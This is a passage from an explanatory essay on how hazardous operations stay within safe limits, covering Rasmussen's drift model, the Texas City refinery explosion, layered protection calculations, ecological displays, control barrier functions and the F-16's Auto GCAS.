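Rasmussen argued that nobody can list every disturbance in a real workplace. A HAZOP partly avoids this problem by starting from variables such as pressure, because a pipe or vessel has only a few of them. The team considers "more pressure" even if nobody has thought of every cause, and the relief valve will open whatever the cause. But the team still has to imagine the causes to size the valve. It also usually considers one deviation at a time, so it can miss an accident that requires two harmless-looking faults together.

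The federal guidance acknowledges that every hazard analysis method has limitations and depends on good judgement, and advises teams to record their assumptions. The results also have to reach the people who write the limits. Chemical Processing describes tables of limits that left out important variables, often because the staff who compiled them had never consulted the hazard analysis.

### Calculating the protection from several layers

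A HAZOP identifies the safeguards against a deviation, and a layers-of-protection analysis estimates how often an accident would get past all of them. The analyst takes the frequency of the initial fault and multiplies it by the probability that each safeguard fails when needed. Suppose the reactor's pressure control fails once in 10 years. The operator misses or mishandles the alarm 1 time in 10, the trip fails 1 time in 100, and the relief valve fails 1 time in 100. Then:

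0.1 per year × 0.1 × 0.01 × 0.01 = 0.000001 per year

That fault therefore causes one accident per million years. None of the safeguards is extraordinarily reliable, but the three together make accidents this rare.

The multiplication is valid only if the safeguards fail independently. Suppose the alarm and the trip read the same pressure sensor, which is faulty 1 time in 10. When it is faulty, neither works, and only the relief valve remains:

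0.1 per year × 0.1 × 0.01 = 0.0001 per year

The accident rate is now one per 10,000 years, a hundred times worse, even though the plant still appears to have three safeguards. Accidents that happen while the sensor is working add only about 1 per cent. Improving the sensor so that it is faulty 1 time in 100 would reduce the rate to about one per 90,000 years, still eleven times worse than with independent safeguards. If the control system shared the sensor too, a false low reading could start the pressure rise and disable the alarm and trip at the same time.

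The risk of an accident also depends on maintenance. A trip normally does nothing, so it can fail without anyone noticing. If it develops a hidden fault once in 50 years on average and technicians test it every year, a fault lasts about six months before they find it, so the trip is out of action about 1 per cent of the time. If managers save money by testing every four years, the figure rises to about 4 per cent and accidents become four times as likely, even though the pressure limits have not changed.

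Nobody can check a figure of one in a million years by watching a plant. Its accuracy depends on the failure rates used and on the assumption that failures are independent. The calculation is more useful for comparing designs, since it shows that a separate sensor for the trip would improve safety far more than a slightly better alarm.

### Displays that show the boundary

An alarm comes after the pressure has left its normal range. An operator who could see the margin shrinking might act earlier, and this is one reason Rasmussen wanted to make boundaries visible. He and Kim Vicente developed a method called ecological interface design to do so. Van Paassen, Borst and colleagues (2018) write in *Ecological Interface Design for Vehicle Locomotion Control* that displays in conventional control rooms contained all the necessary data but did not organise them to show the constraints that mattered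 for control. Ecological displays show those constraints graphically, including balances of mass and energy. For a tank, a line could join a bar for inflow to a bar for outflow, and its slope would show at a glance whether the tank was filling or emptying. The name comes from the work of J. J. Gibson, and van Paassen's group compares the displays to the "field of safe travel" that Gibson and Crooks described for drivers.

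*Providing Operator Support during Monitoring for Unanticipated Events through Ecological Interface Design* (Lau, Jamieson and colleagues, 2008) describes the most realistic of the experiments, which took place in a simulator of a 1,200-megawatt nuclear plant. Six licensed crews from an identical plant each worked through six scenarios, using traditional displays, an improved version of them, and ecological displays. Plant procedures covered the faults in only three of the scenarios. A process expert scored the turbine operators' actions against solutions experts had prepared beforehand, and the researchers adjusted the scores for workload.

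Averaged over all conditions, the type of display made no significant difference (p = 0.41). The ecological displays had a marked advantage only in the minutes before the first alarm, in scenarios with faults that the procedures did not cover. Lau and colleagues had also expected a benefit once operators began dealing with such faults, but found none. This pattern was statistically significant (p = 0.02) and accounted for 12 per cent of the variation in scores, but with six crews and several effects under test, the result needs repeating. The early advantage fits the purpose of the method, which is to help when nobody has written down the right steps.

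Jamieson (2007), in *Ecological Interface Design for Petrochemical Process Control*, had professional operators use an industrial simulator with either their current displays or one of two ecological displays, which showed the constraints on the process. Operators finished faster and made fewer control actions with either ecological display than with their current ones. Only the ecological display that added information about their tasks also improved their fault diagnosis and performance scores.

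A study at a North American ethylene plant found larger differences, although its displays were not strictly ecological. Chemical Processing's *ASM Outperforms Traditional Interface* (2006) reports how 21 operators handled matched faults on training simulators. Eleven used displays that combined an overview, details and continuous trends, and ten used traditional single-window displays.

| Measure | Newer displays | Traditional displays |
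|---|---|---|
| Detected the fault before the first alarm | 48% | 10% |
| Average time to deal with it | 10.6 minutes | 18.1 minutes |
| Dealt with it successfully | 96% | 70% |

The two groups came from different units of the plant, and each used the displays it already worked with, so differences between the units or their staff could explain part of the gap. The research consortium behind the newer design, led by the control-system supplier Honeywell, also had a stake in the result.

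Ecological displays combine readings from many sensors, so bad readings might distort the whole picture. St-Cyr, Jamieson and Vicente (2013) tested this on a simulated heating and water-flow process by gradually adding random noise to some of the sensors. At every level of noise, people with the ecological display reached their targets faster and controlled the process more steadily than people with the comparison display. A sensor stuck at a plausible value is a worse problem than random noise, because it could make a dangerous state look safe on any display.

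### What the method depends on

*Ecological Interface Design*, a review by Bennett and Flach (2019), found that these displays had been remarkably successful where physical laws set the constraints, as in process control, but that researchers had largely ignored work where people's intentions set them, such as searching for information. The reactor's other limits also depend on physical laws. Engineers can calculate a bursting pressure because the strength of steel follows known laws, and they can decide where to set an alarm because they can estimate how fast the pressure will rise.

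The important variables must also be measurable. A high-pressure trip is useless if its sensor is wrong or the pressure exceeds the sensor's range. Before the 2005 Texas City refinery explosion, described in the next section, the liquid in a column rose above the range of its level instrument.

The plant also needs a safe state to go to, and time to reach it. For many reactors, that state has the feed stopped and the cooling still running. The trip has to act while the plant can still reach the safe state. Control theorists express this requirement with invariant sets (explained in the section on control theory). Chemical Processing's *How Good Are Techniques For Handling Abnormal Situations?* describes "safe park" automation, which moves a plant to a safe holding state when something fails, rather than shutting it down completely. In simulated valve failures, operators needed about eight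 control moves with it and about 120 without it.

Even under these favourable conditions, plants use written procedures as well as limits. The federal rule requires written steps for seven phases of operation, including start-up, temporary operation and emergency shutdown. At start-up, for example, a cold, empty reactor is outside its normal temperature range, so operators need instructions on how to warm it and in what order to open the valves, together with separate limits that apply during start-up. Once the reactor is within its normal limits, operators are free to adjust the process as long as it stays within them.

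## Why do operations drift towards the edge?

Rasmussen pictured a workplace as a space with three boundaries. An organisation loses too much money to carry on if it crosses the boundary of economic failure, and its staff cannot keep up if it crosses the boundary of unacceptable workload. If it crosses the boundary of acceptable performance, people may lose control of the hazard and cause an accident.

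Managers press for lower costs, which moves the operating point away from economic failure. Workers look for ways to save effort, which moves it away from overload. Together these pressures push it towards the boundary of acceptable performance. Safety campaigns push the other way, but a saving in money or effort is noticeable the same week, while a smaller safety margin usually isn't.

People find many of these savings by chance. Conditions differ from day to day, so people keep varying how they work. Rasmussen compared these variations to Brownian movement, the random jostling of molecules in a gas. Suppose a technician is supposed to close two valves before working on a pump. One day scaffolding blocks the second valve, so he closes only the first. The job takes 20 minutes instead of 40, and nothing goes wrong. The next month the scaffolding is gone, but he again closes only the first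 valve. He never decides to accept more risk. Rasmussen expected many small adaptations like this to add up to a systematic migration towards the boundary.

Hazardous plants have several layers of protection. If one is missing, the others still prevent an accident, so its loss often has no immediate visible effect. In the reactor example from the previous section, the operator deals with most pressure faults, so the plant needs its automatic trip only about once a century. If somebody disconnects the trip, an accident becomes a hundred times as likely, but the staff could work there their whole careers without noticing a difference. Rasmussen concluded that such defences are likely to decay systematically over time where cost pressure dominates.

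As with the oil spill described earlier, one person's safe boundary can depend on other people's decisions. In 1987 the ferry *Herald of Free Enterprise* capsized off the Belgian port of Zeebrugge after sailing with its bow doors open, and 193 people died. Rasmussen traced the accident to decisions in several departments and companies. A shipyard had added equipment to the ship, trucking companies routinely sent excess loads, and passenger numbers were too high, all of which reduced its stability. Managers had transferred the ship to Zeebrugge, where the different berth changed the docking procedure. Time pressure and the crew's working patterns encouraged unsafe shortcuts. An analyst can map these decisions afterwards, but none of the people involved could see them all while they were making their own part of the operation cheaper or faster.

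Rasmussen argued that preventing the final mistake in such a case would achieve little, because another ordinary variation in somebody's behaviour would very likely cause the accident later. His argument is less convincing where one measure blocks a whole class of causes, as a relief valve does.

### How the accepted limit moves

Only accidents show unambiguously where the boundary of acceptable performance lies. *Going solid* (Cook and Rasmussen, 2005) therefore added a marginal boundary to the model. This is the limit that an organisation treats as acceptable in practice, some way inside the true boundary. Deliberately crossing it breaks the organisation's norms. People who notice that they have crossed it try to get back at once, and they often call the episode a near miss.

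Organisations usually pull the marginal boundary inwards in one step after a painful and well-publicised accident, but it may creep outwards during long periods without accidents. Cost and workload encourage people to test the boundary by going a little beyond it, which Cook and Rasmussen call "flirting with the margin". When no accident follows, the boundary starts to look too cautious, and the organisation begins to work regularly in what used to be the margin.

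A storage tank might have an agreed maximum fill level of 80 per cent. In a busy week the staff fill it to 83 per cent without any trouble, and after several such weeks the manager raises the maximum to 85. Those weeks show that 83 per cent was safe under those conditions, but not how much margin remains or whether 85 per cent would be safe if a pump failed to stop on time.

Sociologists describe a similar process as the normalisation of deviance, a term from Diane Vaughan's study of the 1986 *Challenger* space shuttle disaster. People come to see a practice that violates safety norms as normal because they repeatedly follow it without a disaster. *The Normalization of Deviance in AI Development* (2026) contrasts this with the "amoral calculator" explanation, in which managers knowingly break a rule because they expect to gain more than they lose. The difference matters for prevention because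 the threat of a larger fine may not change the behaviour of managers who sincerely believe a practice is normal and so don't think they are breaking a rule. The same paper applies the concept to AI developers, and the section on regulators and developers discusses changes those developers have made to their own safety thresholds.

### Going solid

The size of the operating point's movements can also change suddenly. Nuclear plant operators say a boiler "goes solid" when it fills completely with liquid water. A boiler is manageable only while it contains both steam and water, and its behaviour changes abruptly without the steam. Cook and Rasmussen used the term for hospitals where every unit is full.

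In a hospital with spare beds, a problem in one unit has little effect on the others. If intensive care is full, for example, a new patient can wait in the recovery room. In one reported case, both intensive care and the ordinary wards had been full for several weeks. Near the end of a routine operation, a nurse called the recovery room to arrange the patient's transfer and learned that it was full. One of the patients there should have gone straight to intensive care, but someone who was well enough for an ordinary ward occupied the bed. The ward bed that person needed was taken by a man who was ready to go home and was waiting for a relative to collect him, and his wait was holding up an operating room.

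The hospital stayed "solid", or full, for about five weeks. Nurses and administrators matched each new surgical patient with a current patient they expected to leave, and senior managers became involved in decisions about individual beds. Staff in a full hospital also have reasons to hide spare capacity. They may report that an empty bed is being cleaned, or keep a recovered patient in intensive care to hold the bed for a later operation. Either tactic helps one unit but keeps the whole hospital full. Going solid can be profitable because it spreads the hospital's fixed costs over more patients.

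In another of their cases, the hospital was full and staff had gradually relaxed a limit. They had got used to starting operations before an intensive-care bed was free, assuming one would be available by the end. Once, after they had anaesthetised a patient, an intensive-care patient who was due to leave became more seriously ill, and they had to cancel the operation. The routine had worked only as long as other patients recovered on schedule.

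### Why larger fluctuations matter

A calculation shows how much the size of the movements matters. Suppose the operating point starts 10 units from the boundary and drifts 0.1 units closer each week. Drift alone would take 100 weeks to reach the boundary. The point also moves at random, by an amount with a standard deviation of *s* units a week, and each week's movement starts from wherever the last one ended. The probability of reaching the boundary within *T* weeks is

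P = Φ((*vT* − *g*) / *s*√*T*) + e^(2*vg*/*s*²) × Φ((−*vT* − *g*) / *s*√*T*)

where *g* is the starting margin, *v* is the weekly drift, and Φ(*z*) is the probability that a standard normal variable is below *z*. *Agentic AI Systems and Financial Stability, From Model Risk to Systemic Risk* (2026) uses the same mathematics of drift and random movement for AI agents in finance. Over 20 weeks, the results are:

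| Standard deviation of weekly movement | Chance of crossing without drift | Chance of crossing with drift |
|---|---|---|
| 1 unit | 3% | 6% |
| 3 units | 46% | 51% |

The average position after 20 weeks is the same in both rows with drift, 8 units from the boundary. A manager who looked only at the average would see no difference between an operation with a 6 per cent chance of crossing and one with a 51 per cent chance. (The formula treats movement as continuous. If the point could cross only at the end of a week, the figures would be about 5 and 43 per cent.)

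When fluctuations are large, drift has little effect over 20 weeks but matters more over longer periods. With fluctuations of 1 unit, the chance of crossing the boundary within 100 weeks is about 67 per cent with drift and 32 per cent without it. Drift also reduces the margin that protects against later fluctuations. If the point starts 5 units from the boundary instead of 10, the chance of crossing within 20 weeks rises from 6 to 41 per cent. A hospital that goes solid after years of creep has both a smaller margin and larger fluctuations. The calculation leaves out attempts to pull the operating point back, which real organisations make when they notice it has moved.

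### The Texas City refinery explosion

On 23 March 2005, an explosion at BP's refinery in Texas City killed 15 people and injured 180. The U.S. Chemical Safety Board's *Refinery Explosion and Fire* (2007) describes how it happened during the restart of a 52-metre distillation tower, which separated lighter from heavier hydrocarbons. Under the written procedure, operators were supposed to fill the bottom of the tower to about 2 metres and then let liquid flow out as more came in. The level instrument covered only part of the bottom 2.7 metres, so once the liquid rose above that height, operators could not readily tell how much the tower held.

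They often filled it higher than the procedure allowed, as a sensible precaution. The level tended to swing up and down during a startup, and if it fell too low, the flow to a furnace would stop, which could damage the furnace and halt the startup.

The investigators used the refinery's computer records to reconstruct 19 startups over five years, the last of which ended in the explosion. The liquid rose above the instrument's range in 15 of them and stayed there for more than an hour in eight. The level passed the high alarm setting 65 times and spent more than 50 hours above it, while the low alarm went off only nine times, for a total of about five hours. The level and the pressure both stayed within their limits in only one startup. Yet nobody at the refinery treated any of the 18 earlier startups as abnormal or investigated them.

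In trying to avoid damaging the furnace, a danger they knew about, the operators moved towards another that they did not recognise. BP's safe operating limits for the tower included pressure but no maximum liquid level. The company also had a computer program meant to notify managers whenever a unit left its operating envelope, but nobody had ever switched on its reporting feature. The program had no upper limit for the liquid level either, so it would have missed the high levels even with reporting switched on.

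Other defences had been weak for years. The tower's relief valves discharged into a drum with a stack open to the air, a design from the 1950s. A flare would have burned the escaping vapour safely. Federal inspectors cited a similar drum as unsafe in 1992 but later withdrew the citation. The refinery's previous owner, Amoco, replaced this unit's drum with similar equipment in 1997. In 2002, BP engineers proposed connecting it to a flare, but the company chose a cheaper option. Between 1994 and 2004 the unit's drum was involved in eight serious incidents, including two fires, and the owners investigated only three of the eight. BP also set targets to cut the refinery's budget by 25 per cent in 1999 and another 25 per cent in 2005, and the central training department shrank from 28 people to eight.

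Before the final startup, operators reported that the level instrument needed repair. Supervisors postponed the repair until after the startup because the schedule left too little time. Technicians had begun testing the alarms when a supervisor told them there was no time for more checks. He then initialled the form to show that the checks were complete. A glass gauge that should have let staff see the level directly had been unreadable for several years.

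The night shift filled the tower to about 4 metres. One high-level alarm sounded and stayed on, while a separate backup alarm never worked. The day shift took over with a one-line note in the logbook. After a confused discussion about which storage tanks were full, the control-room operator closed the valve that let liquid out of the bottom. The crew then pumped liquid in for more than three hours with almost none leaving, although a faulty flow reading suggested that some was. They also heated the tower, which made the liquid expand. The level instrument showed a slow fall, which the operator thought was normal during heating:

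| Time | Level on the instrument | Actual level |
|---|---|---|
| 11:16 | 2.6 m | 20 m |
| 11:50 | 2.6 m | 30 m |
| 12:42 | 2.4 m | 43 m |
| 13:04 | 2.4 m | 48 m |

At 13:14, liquid spilled over the top into a pipe that led down to the relief valves. Its weight raised the pressure, and the valves opened for six minutes. About 196,000 litres flowed towards the drum, which overflowed. Liquid shot out of the stack and evaporated into a flammable cloud, which an idling pickup truck probably ignited. All the dead were contractors who were not needed for the startup. They were working in or near temporary trailers, which BP had placed as close as 37 metres to the drum.

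Much of this fits Rasmussen's model. Operators adapted a procedure to make startups run smoothly, managers cut costs, and earlier successes concealed the danger. The case fits less well with the model's claim that operations move towards the edge over time. The totals for the 19 startups show that filling the tower too high was common throughout the period, but not that operators filled it higher over the years. The refinery may have drifted to the edge before 2000 and stayed there, or it may never have run the tower as the procedure required.

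### Rasmussen's three remedies

One remedy is to widen the margin between normal operation and loss of control, for instance with better equipment. Rasmussen expected people to adapt and use up much of the extra margin, as Gibson and Crooks had predicted for better brakes. He cited studies that found this effect after the introduction of anti-lock brakes and separate bicycle paths. Some psychologists explain it as risk homeostasis, in which people try to keep the risk they perceive constant. Rasmussen thought that people respond to how the task feels near the point where they lose control, rather than to an abstract level of risk.

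An improvement could even make an activity more dangerous. Suppose old tyres start to slide gradually at 80 kilometres an hour on a bend, which gives the driver time to slow down. New tyres grip until 100, then lose grip suddenly. A driver who adapts by taking the bend at 95 has a smaller margin and less chance of recovering. Safety therefore depends on how easily people can recover, as well as on where the limit is.

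However, compensation is unlikely to cancel every improvement. If people always used up all of each new margin, the long-term falls in accident rates that McDermid and colleagues found would be hard to explain. The studies Rasmussen cited are from the 1980s and 1990s, so they are better evidence that compensation can happen than of how large it usually is.

Safety campaigns are another remedy. They counter the pressures to reduce cost and effort, but Rasmussen warned that they work only while they continue, because the pressures never stop. A campaign can also target the wrong hazards. At Texas City, campaigns and rewards focused on injuries to individual workers, such as those from falls. BP took the very low injury rate as a sign that the refinery was safe, although the rate was a poor measure of the risk of an explosion.

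Rasmussen preferred to identify the boundaries of safe operation, make them visible, and let people learn to cope near them. The pressures would remain, but people could see how close they were to danger. He also thought this approach could make work more efficient. Operating close to a known boundary might be safer than requiring an excessive margin, since people under pressure tend to erode such a margin unpredictably.

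Cook and Rasmussen's later paper raises a difficulty for this remedy. If people can learn exactly where the boundary is only from accidents, there may be nothing precise to display. The objection has less force for physical equipment. Engineers at Texas City knew the height of the tower, and an instrument covering its full height could have shown the liquid approaching the top. But people also have to believe that a displayed limit matters. The refinery's operators had run the tower with the liquid above the high-level alarm setting for more than 50 hours of startup time, and the alarm had come to mean very little to them. Perhaps they would have reacted differently if they had known what an overfilled tower could do.

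### What would count against the model?

Drift is easy to see after an accident because investigators know the outcome and can trace the sequence of decisions that led to it. Nobody investigates similar decisions at a plant that never explodes. Rasmussen's main examples, Bhopal, Flixborough, Zeebrugge and Chernobyl, were all disasters. To know whether overfilling a tower was a sign of approaching disaster, investigators would also need to know how many refineries overfilled their towers for years without an accident.

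The model also fits almost any outcome. If a plant has an accident, the pressures were too strong, and if it doesn't, the safety campaign held them back or the boundary was further away than people thought. Guidance from the Flight Safety Foundation, for example, says that "practical drift inevitably occurs" in aviation organisations, and that it can lead either towards an accident or back towards following every rule. No observation could contradict a claim that drift always happens and may go in either direction.

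Rasmussen's version is more specific, because it predicts the direction and the cause. A fair test would follow a group of plants, chosen before any accident, for perhaps ten years and record how close each one ran to its written limits. If Rasmussen is right, plants under heavier cost pressure should move towards their limits faster, unless something counteracts the pressure. If Cook and Rasmussen are right, limits should also loosen during quiet periods and tighten after publicised accidents. Rasmussen's model would be wrong about the cause if cost cuts made no difference, or if plants without cost pressure drifted just as fast. It would be wrong about the danger if the plants that moved furthest had no more accidents than the rest. In 2005, Cook and Rasmussen wrote that there were few research results on how operating points and marginal boundaries move.

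Researchers have simulated Rasmussen's model on a computer. In the simulation, pressure for better performance pushed the accepted limit outwards until the organisation was operating close to the margin. This shows that Rasmussen's assumptions are enough to produce the behaviour he described. Because the researchers built those assumptions into the simulation, it can't show that real organisations work the same way.

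*On the Edge*, an in-depth comparison of two nuclear plants with contrasting safety reputations, provides better evidence because it does not start from a disaster. After a large cut in resources, the plant with the stronger reputation moved towards the limit of safe operation, as Rasmussen would have predicted. The plant then responded to this drift by changing how it worked. The study concludes that a shortage of resources can start a drift without making catastrophe inevitable, because organisations can recognise the danger and stabilise themselves. Organisations near the edge typically replaced staff, hired consultants and copied other organisations' methods, though often only after a painful public incident. Two plants are too few to show how often organisations correct their own drift.

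Measuring drift while it happens has proved difficult. Krasnovsky (2026), in *Toward Operationalizing Rasmussen in Evolving Software Systems*, notes that two software engineers, Brooker and Hochstein, had already applied Rasmussen's ideas to keeping online services running, but had no procedure for measuring drift. Krasnovsky built one based on retries. When a request to another program fails, software can try again, which often works but adds load to the system. In his experiments, 667 requests succeeded only on a third attempt. The retries rescued each of these requests, but together they used up capacity that engineers might need later.

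Krasnovsky's tool tracks retries as a share of all attempts and compares it with a limit. In two of the test runs, retries made up 16.7 per cent of attempts against a limit of 50, a margin of 33.3 percentage points, but the share had been falling in one run and rising in the other. The current margin alone would not have shown this difference. The tool also distinguishes movement of the operating point from movement of the limit. When he lowered the limit from 50 to 20 per cent, the margin shrank to 3.3 points although the software's behaviour had not changed.

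The experiments used eight short recordings with artificial faults. The limits were administrative, and Krasnovsky has not shown that crossing them leads to a service failure. Nor has he tested whether the tool's projections come true. The experiments also leave out organisational pressure, so they cannot test Rasmussen's claim about what causes drift.

It does show that people can track movement towards a written limit without knowing exactly where an accident would begin. The managers at Texas City could have done this too. The records that investigators used to count the earlier startups were already available to them on the refinery's computers, though engineers and supervisors said afterwards that they had not known about the deviations.

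## What does control theory require for staying inside a boundary?

A system that reacts only when it reaches a boundary will often cross it. *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (Hobbs, Mote and colleagues, 2021) gives the example of a car two feet from a wall and travelling towards it at 100 miles an hour. The car has not hit anything yet, but no driver could stop it in time. Control theory therefore distinguishes states that are within the limits from states in which the system can also stay within them.

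The safe set contains every state that breaks no limit. For the car, that means every combination of distance and speed in which it has not touched the wall. An invariant set is one that the system never leaves once inside, given a particular way of controlling it. A recoverable state is one from which some available action can still keep the system safe, and the set of all recoverable states is the largest invariant set that any controller could achieve within the safe set. Mathematicians call it the viability kernel. (Hobbs and colleagues use "constraint set" for all the states that break no limit, and keep "safe set" for an invariant part of it.)

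Invariance is a property of the car and driver together. Starting from the same distance and speed, the car will stay inside the safe set if the driver brakes in time, but not if the driver has fallen asleep.

### How much room a braking car needs

A car can still stop before the wall if

d ≥ vτ + v²/(2a)

where *d* is the distance to the wall, *v* the speed, *τ* the delay before the brakes act, and *a* the rate at which they slow the car. During the delay the car covers *vτ*. It then takes *v*/*a* seconds to stop, at an average speed of *v*/2, which adds *v*²/(2*a*). With a delay of 1 second and braking of 5 m/s²:

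| Speed (m/s) | Distance covered during the delay (m) | Braking distance (m) | Room needed (m) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 10 | 10 | 20 |
| 20 | 20 | 40 | 60 |
| 30 | 30 | 90 | 120 |
| 40 | 40 | 160 | 200 |

A car 80 metres from the wall is recoverable at 20 m/s but not at 30 m/s. At 30 m/s it travels 30 metres before the brakes act, and after 50 metres of full braking it hits the wall at 20 m/s. During the three seconds before impact, the car is still in the safe set but can't avoid leaving it. The set of recoverable states is therefore smaller than the safe set, and the gap between them widens quickly with speed.

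The car's true limit also combines two variables, speed and distance from the wall. A limit on only one of them can't express it, since 30 m/s is fine at 130 metres and 20 m/s is too fast at 50. The limit can also change without the wall moving, because it depends on the brakes and the driver's reaction time. At 20 m/s, brakes twice as strong would cut the room needed from 60 metres to 40, while a driver who took three seconds to react would need 100 metres with the original brakes.

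### Control barrier functions

A driver who knows the formula could cruise at full speed until the last safe moment and then brake as hard as possible. This is safe in theory, but it leaves no room for error and would be uncomfortable for passengers. Engineers would prefer a rule that becomes gradually stricter as the safety margin shrinks.

In the 1940s the mathematician Nagumo proved that a set is invariant if, at every point on its boundary, the system is not moving outwards. His condition applies only at the boundary, so it does not help a controller that is still some way inside. Some later methods went too far the other way and did not allow the margin to shrink anywhere, which would forbid the car to approach the wall at all. Ames, Coogan and colleagues (2019), in *Control Barrier Functions*, describe these methods as stronger than necessary. The modern control barrier function lets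 the margin shrink, but more and more slowly as it runs out:

dh/dt ≥ −αh(x)

Here *x* is the state of the system, which for the car is its distance and speed. The function *h* turns that state into a single number, positive inside the set, zero on its boundary and negative outside. Its rate of change, d*h*/d*t*, depends on what the controller does, and an action is allowed only if it satisfies the inequality. The constant *α* sets how fast the margin may shrink in proportion to its size. With *α* at 0.2 per second, a margin of 100 metres may shrink by 20 metres a second, a margin of 10 metres by 2, and a margin of zero not at all. A controller that always used its full allowance would halve the margin every 3.5 seconds and never reach zero. (The general theory allows other increasing functions of *h*; multiplying by a constant, as *Representing Differential Inclusions as Monads* (2026) does,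 is the simplest.)

The designer has to choose *h* so that it marks recoverable states. The distance to the wall would be a poor choice, because it can still be positive when the car is certain to crash. If we ignore the delay, a better choice is the distance left over after an emergency stop:

h = d − v²/(2a)

If the car brakes at a rate *b*, this margin changes at the rate −*v* + *vb*/*a*. Putting that into the inequality and rearranging gives the least braking allowed:

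b ≥ a(1 − αh/v)

At 20 m/s, with brakes capable of 5 m/s², the rule requires:

| Distance to the wall (m) | Margin h (m) | Least braking with α = 0.2 (m/s²) | Least braking with α = 1 (m/s²) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 140 | 100 | 0 | None, and the car may speed up |
| 100 | 60 | 2 | None, and the car may speed up |
| 60 | 20 | 4 | 0 |
| 50 | 10 | 4.5 | 2.5 |
| 40 | 0 | 5 | 5 |

Both columns end in full braking at 40 metres, the last point at which the car can stop. The smaller *α* starts restricting the driver 80 metres earlier. *Tunable Real-Time Safety Filters via Set-Based Control Barrier Functions* (2025) uses a similar constant to adjust a filter between intervening early and gently and only checking that the next step stays inside the set.

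A safety filter applies the inequality to somebody else's decisions. It takes the action that the driver or main controller wants, *u*<sub>wanted</sub>, and finds the action *u* that makes

‖u − u<sub>wanted</sub>‖²

as small as possible while satisfying the inequality. Suppose the car is 100 metres away and *α* is 0.2. If the driver brakes at 3 m/s², the filter changes nothing, because the rule requires only 2. If the driver brakes at 1, the filter raises it to 2. Where the filter can also steer, many combinations of steering and braking may be allowed, and it picks the one nearest to what the driver was doing.

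The inequality is also useful outside the set, where *h* is negative. The right-hand side is then positive, so the margin has to grow. Ames and colleagues point out that noise or model errors may push a real system over the boundary, and that a filter of this kind will then drive it back. The filter can do this only if it has power in reserve, which it lacks in a car that is already braking fully and still needs two more metres.

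A filter can keep a system safe but stop it from doing its job, just as traffic lights that always stay red satisfy Wayne's rule about junctions but let no traffic through. *Control Barrier Function-Based Safety Filters* (2025) studies cases in which the filtered system stops in the wrong place, circles endlessly or moves away without limit.

### Supervising a controller that nobody can verify

Runtime assurance is attractive because the filter does not need to know how the main controller reaches its decisions. Engineers let an unverified controller act, and the filter checks its commands as it runs. The controller may be a person, a complicated program or a neural network. Hobbs and colleagues argue that verifying the safety mechanism does not become harder as the main controller grows more complex, and that engineers need not repeat the verification every time they change that controller.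 They add that the mechanism should increase confidence in a controller rather than replace it.

The oldest common design, called Simplex, has three parts besides the main controller: a monitor, a simple backup controller that engineers have verified, and a switch. When the monitor detects an imminent violation, the switch hands control to the backup. An automatic trip in a chemical plant follows the same logic. One drawback is chatter, in which control flips rapidly back and forth near the boundary and wears out the equipment. Designers can prevent this by making the backup hold control until a separate release condition is met, or by using a filter that adjusts commands smoothly.

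The monitor has to determine whether the current state is recoverable. For a car this takes one formula, but calculating the whole set of recoverable states becomes impractical for systems with many variables. Designers often simulate the backup manoeuvre from the current state instead. If the predicted path breaks no limit and ends somewhere known to be safe, the state is recoverable. A car could end by standing still in a safe place, while an aeroplane, which cannot stop, could end by flying in a circle. This method is cautious because it may reject states from which a better manoeuvre would have worked, but it needs only one simulation at a time. Its predictions become less reliable the further ahead they extend.

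Shielding applies the same idea to reinforcement learning, in which a program learns by trial and error. A shield blocks unsafe actions during training, so the program can make mistakes without causing accidents.

### Automatic ground-collision avoidance

The best-tested example is the Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System, or Auto GCAS, which the US Air Force began using on F-16 fighters in 2014. It continually predicts the path the aircraft would follow in a recovery and compares it with a digital map of the terrain. If that path comes too close to the ground, the system rolls the wings level and pulls up at five times the force of gravity, then returns control to the pilot. Because the manoeuvre is always the same on the F-16, engineers could verify it in advance and pilots are familiar with it.

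In May 2016, a student pilot over Arizona passed out during a turn at nearly nine times the force of gravity. The aircraft dived from above 5,000 metres to below 2,500 in less than ten seconds. His instructor, watching from another jet, shouted "two recover" over the radio three times. The Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto GCAS) pulled the aircraft out of the dive less than 1,000 metres above the ground.

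The system's designers ranked preventing collisions third among its requirements, after doing no harm and not interfering. As Shapiro's *Point of Recovery* words the second requirement, the system must work in the background and let pilots fly low, use weapons, fight other aircraft and keep close formation. It should act only when a collision would otherwise follow. Pilots can override it or switch it off, and it stays inactive during landing and aerial refuelling.

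The designers needed a number for "do not interfere", so researchers in a 1995 study asked pilots to fly at the ground at various speeds and angles and pull up when they no longer felt comfortable. For each run, the researchers calculated how many seconds remained before a recovery would have scraped the ground. They set the threshold at 1.5 seconds. An automatic recovery that begins with less time remaining does not count as a nuisance, because an alert pilot would already have pulled up. At 400 knots, an aircraft covers about 300 metres in 1.5 seconds.

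Putting non-interference ahead of preventing collisions makes sense for safety because pilots could disable the system, and it cannot prevent collisions when it is off. One pilot told researchers that a single false recovery would probably lead pilots to turn it off. Hobbs and colleagues credit the order of the requirements with winning pilots' acceptance. Filters that guard against a hostile or unreliable controller may need a different order, since such a controller should not be able to turn them off.

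The latest official count dates from 2022, when the Air Force credited the system with saving 12 F-16s and three F-22s. The Aviationist's *U.S. Navy Looking to Add AGCAS to Super Hornets and Growlers* (2025) still used that total in November 2025. Lockheed Martin, which makes the system, counts 13 pilots in the 12 F-16s on its page *Auto GCAS*. But the company accepts only one of the three F-22 saves, according to Popular Science's *How software saved a stealth fighter jet—and its pilot—from crashing in Alaska*. In one of the others, an alarm sounded and the disoriented pilot recovered the aircraft himself.

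A count of saves depends on judging what would have happened without the system, and it leaves out crashes the system failed to prevent. Comparing accident rates before and after installation would give stronger evidence. Still, there is little doubt that an unconscious pilot in a steep dive would have crashed, and Shapiro reports that tests before deployment included 1,670 automatic recoveries without a failure. Naval Aviation News (2026) reports that the US Marine Corps pushed for a similar system on its older F/A-18s after seeing F-16 pilots survive.

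The F-22's version uses a fixed boundary, a minimum altitude that the pilot sets and the software treats as an artificial floor. The F-16 and F-35 versions instead calculate a recovery altitude that changes with the terrain throughout the flight.

### A barrier-function filter on a fighter jet

Auto GCAS switches abruptly to its recovery manoeuvre. Singletary, Cohen and colleagues (2026), in *Safety Guardrails in the Sky*, tested a smoother filter, based on control barrier functions, on a modified F-16 in September 2024. To their knowledge it was the first use of the technique on a full-scale aeroplane. The filter repeatedly simulates a backup manoeuvre, a 180-degree turn at constant altitude, and calculates from it how much margin remains. It then mixes the pilot's command with the backup's:

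command = (1 − λ) × pilot + λ × backup, where λ = e^(−βh)

Far from any limit, *h* is large, λ is close to zero and the pilot has full control. At the boundary, λ is 1 and the backup has full control. The constant *β* sets how late control shifts to the backup.

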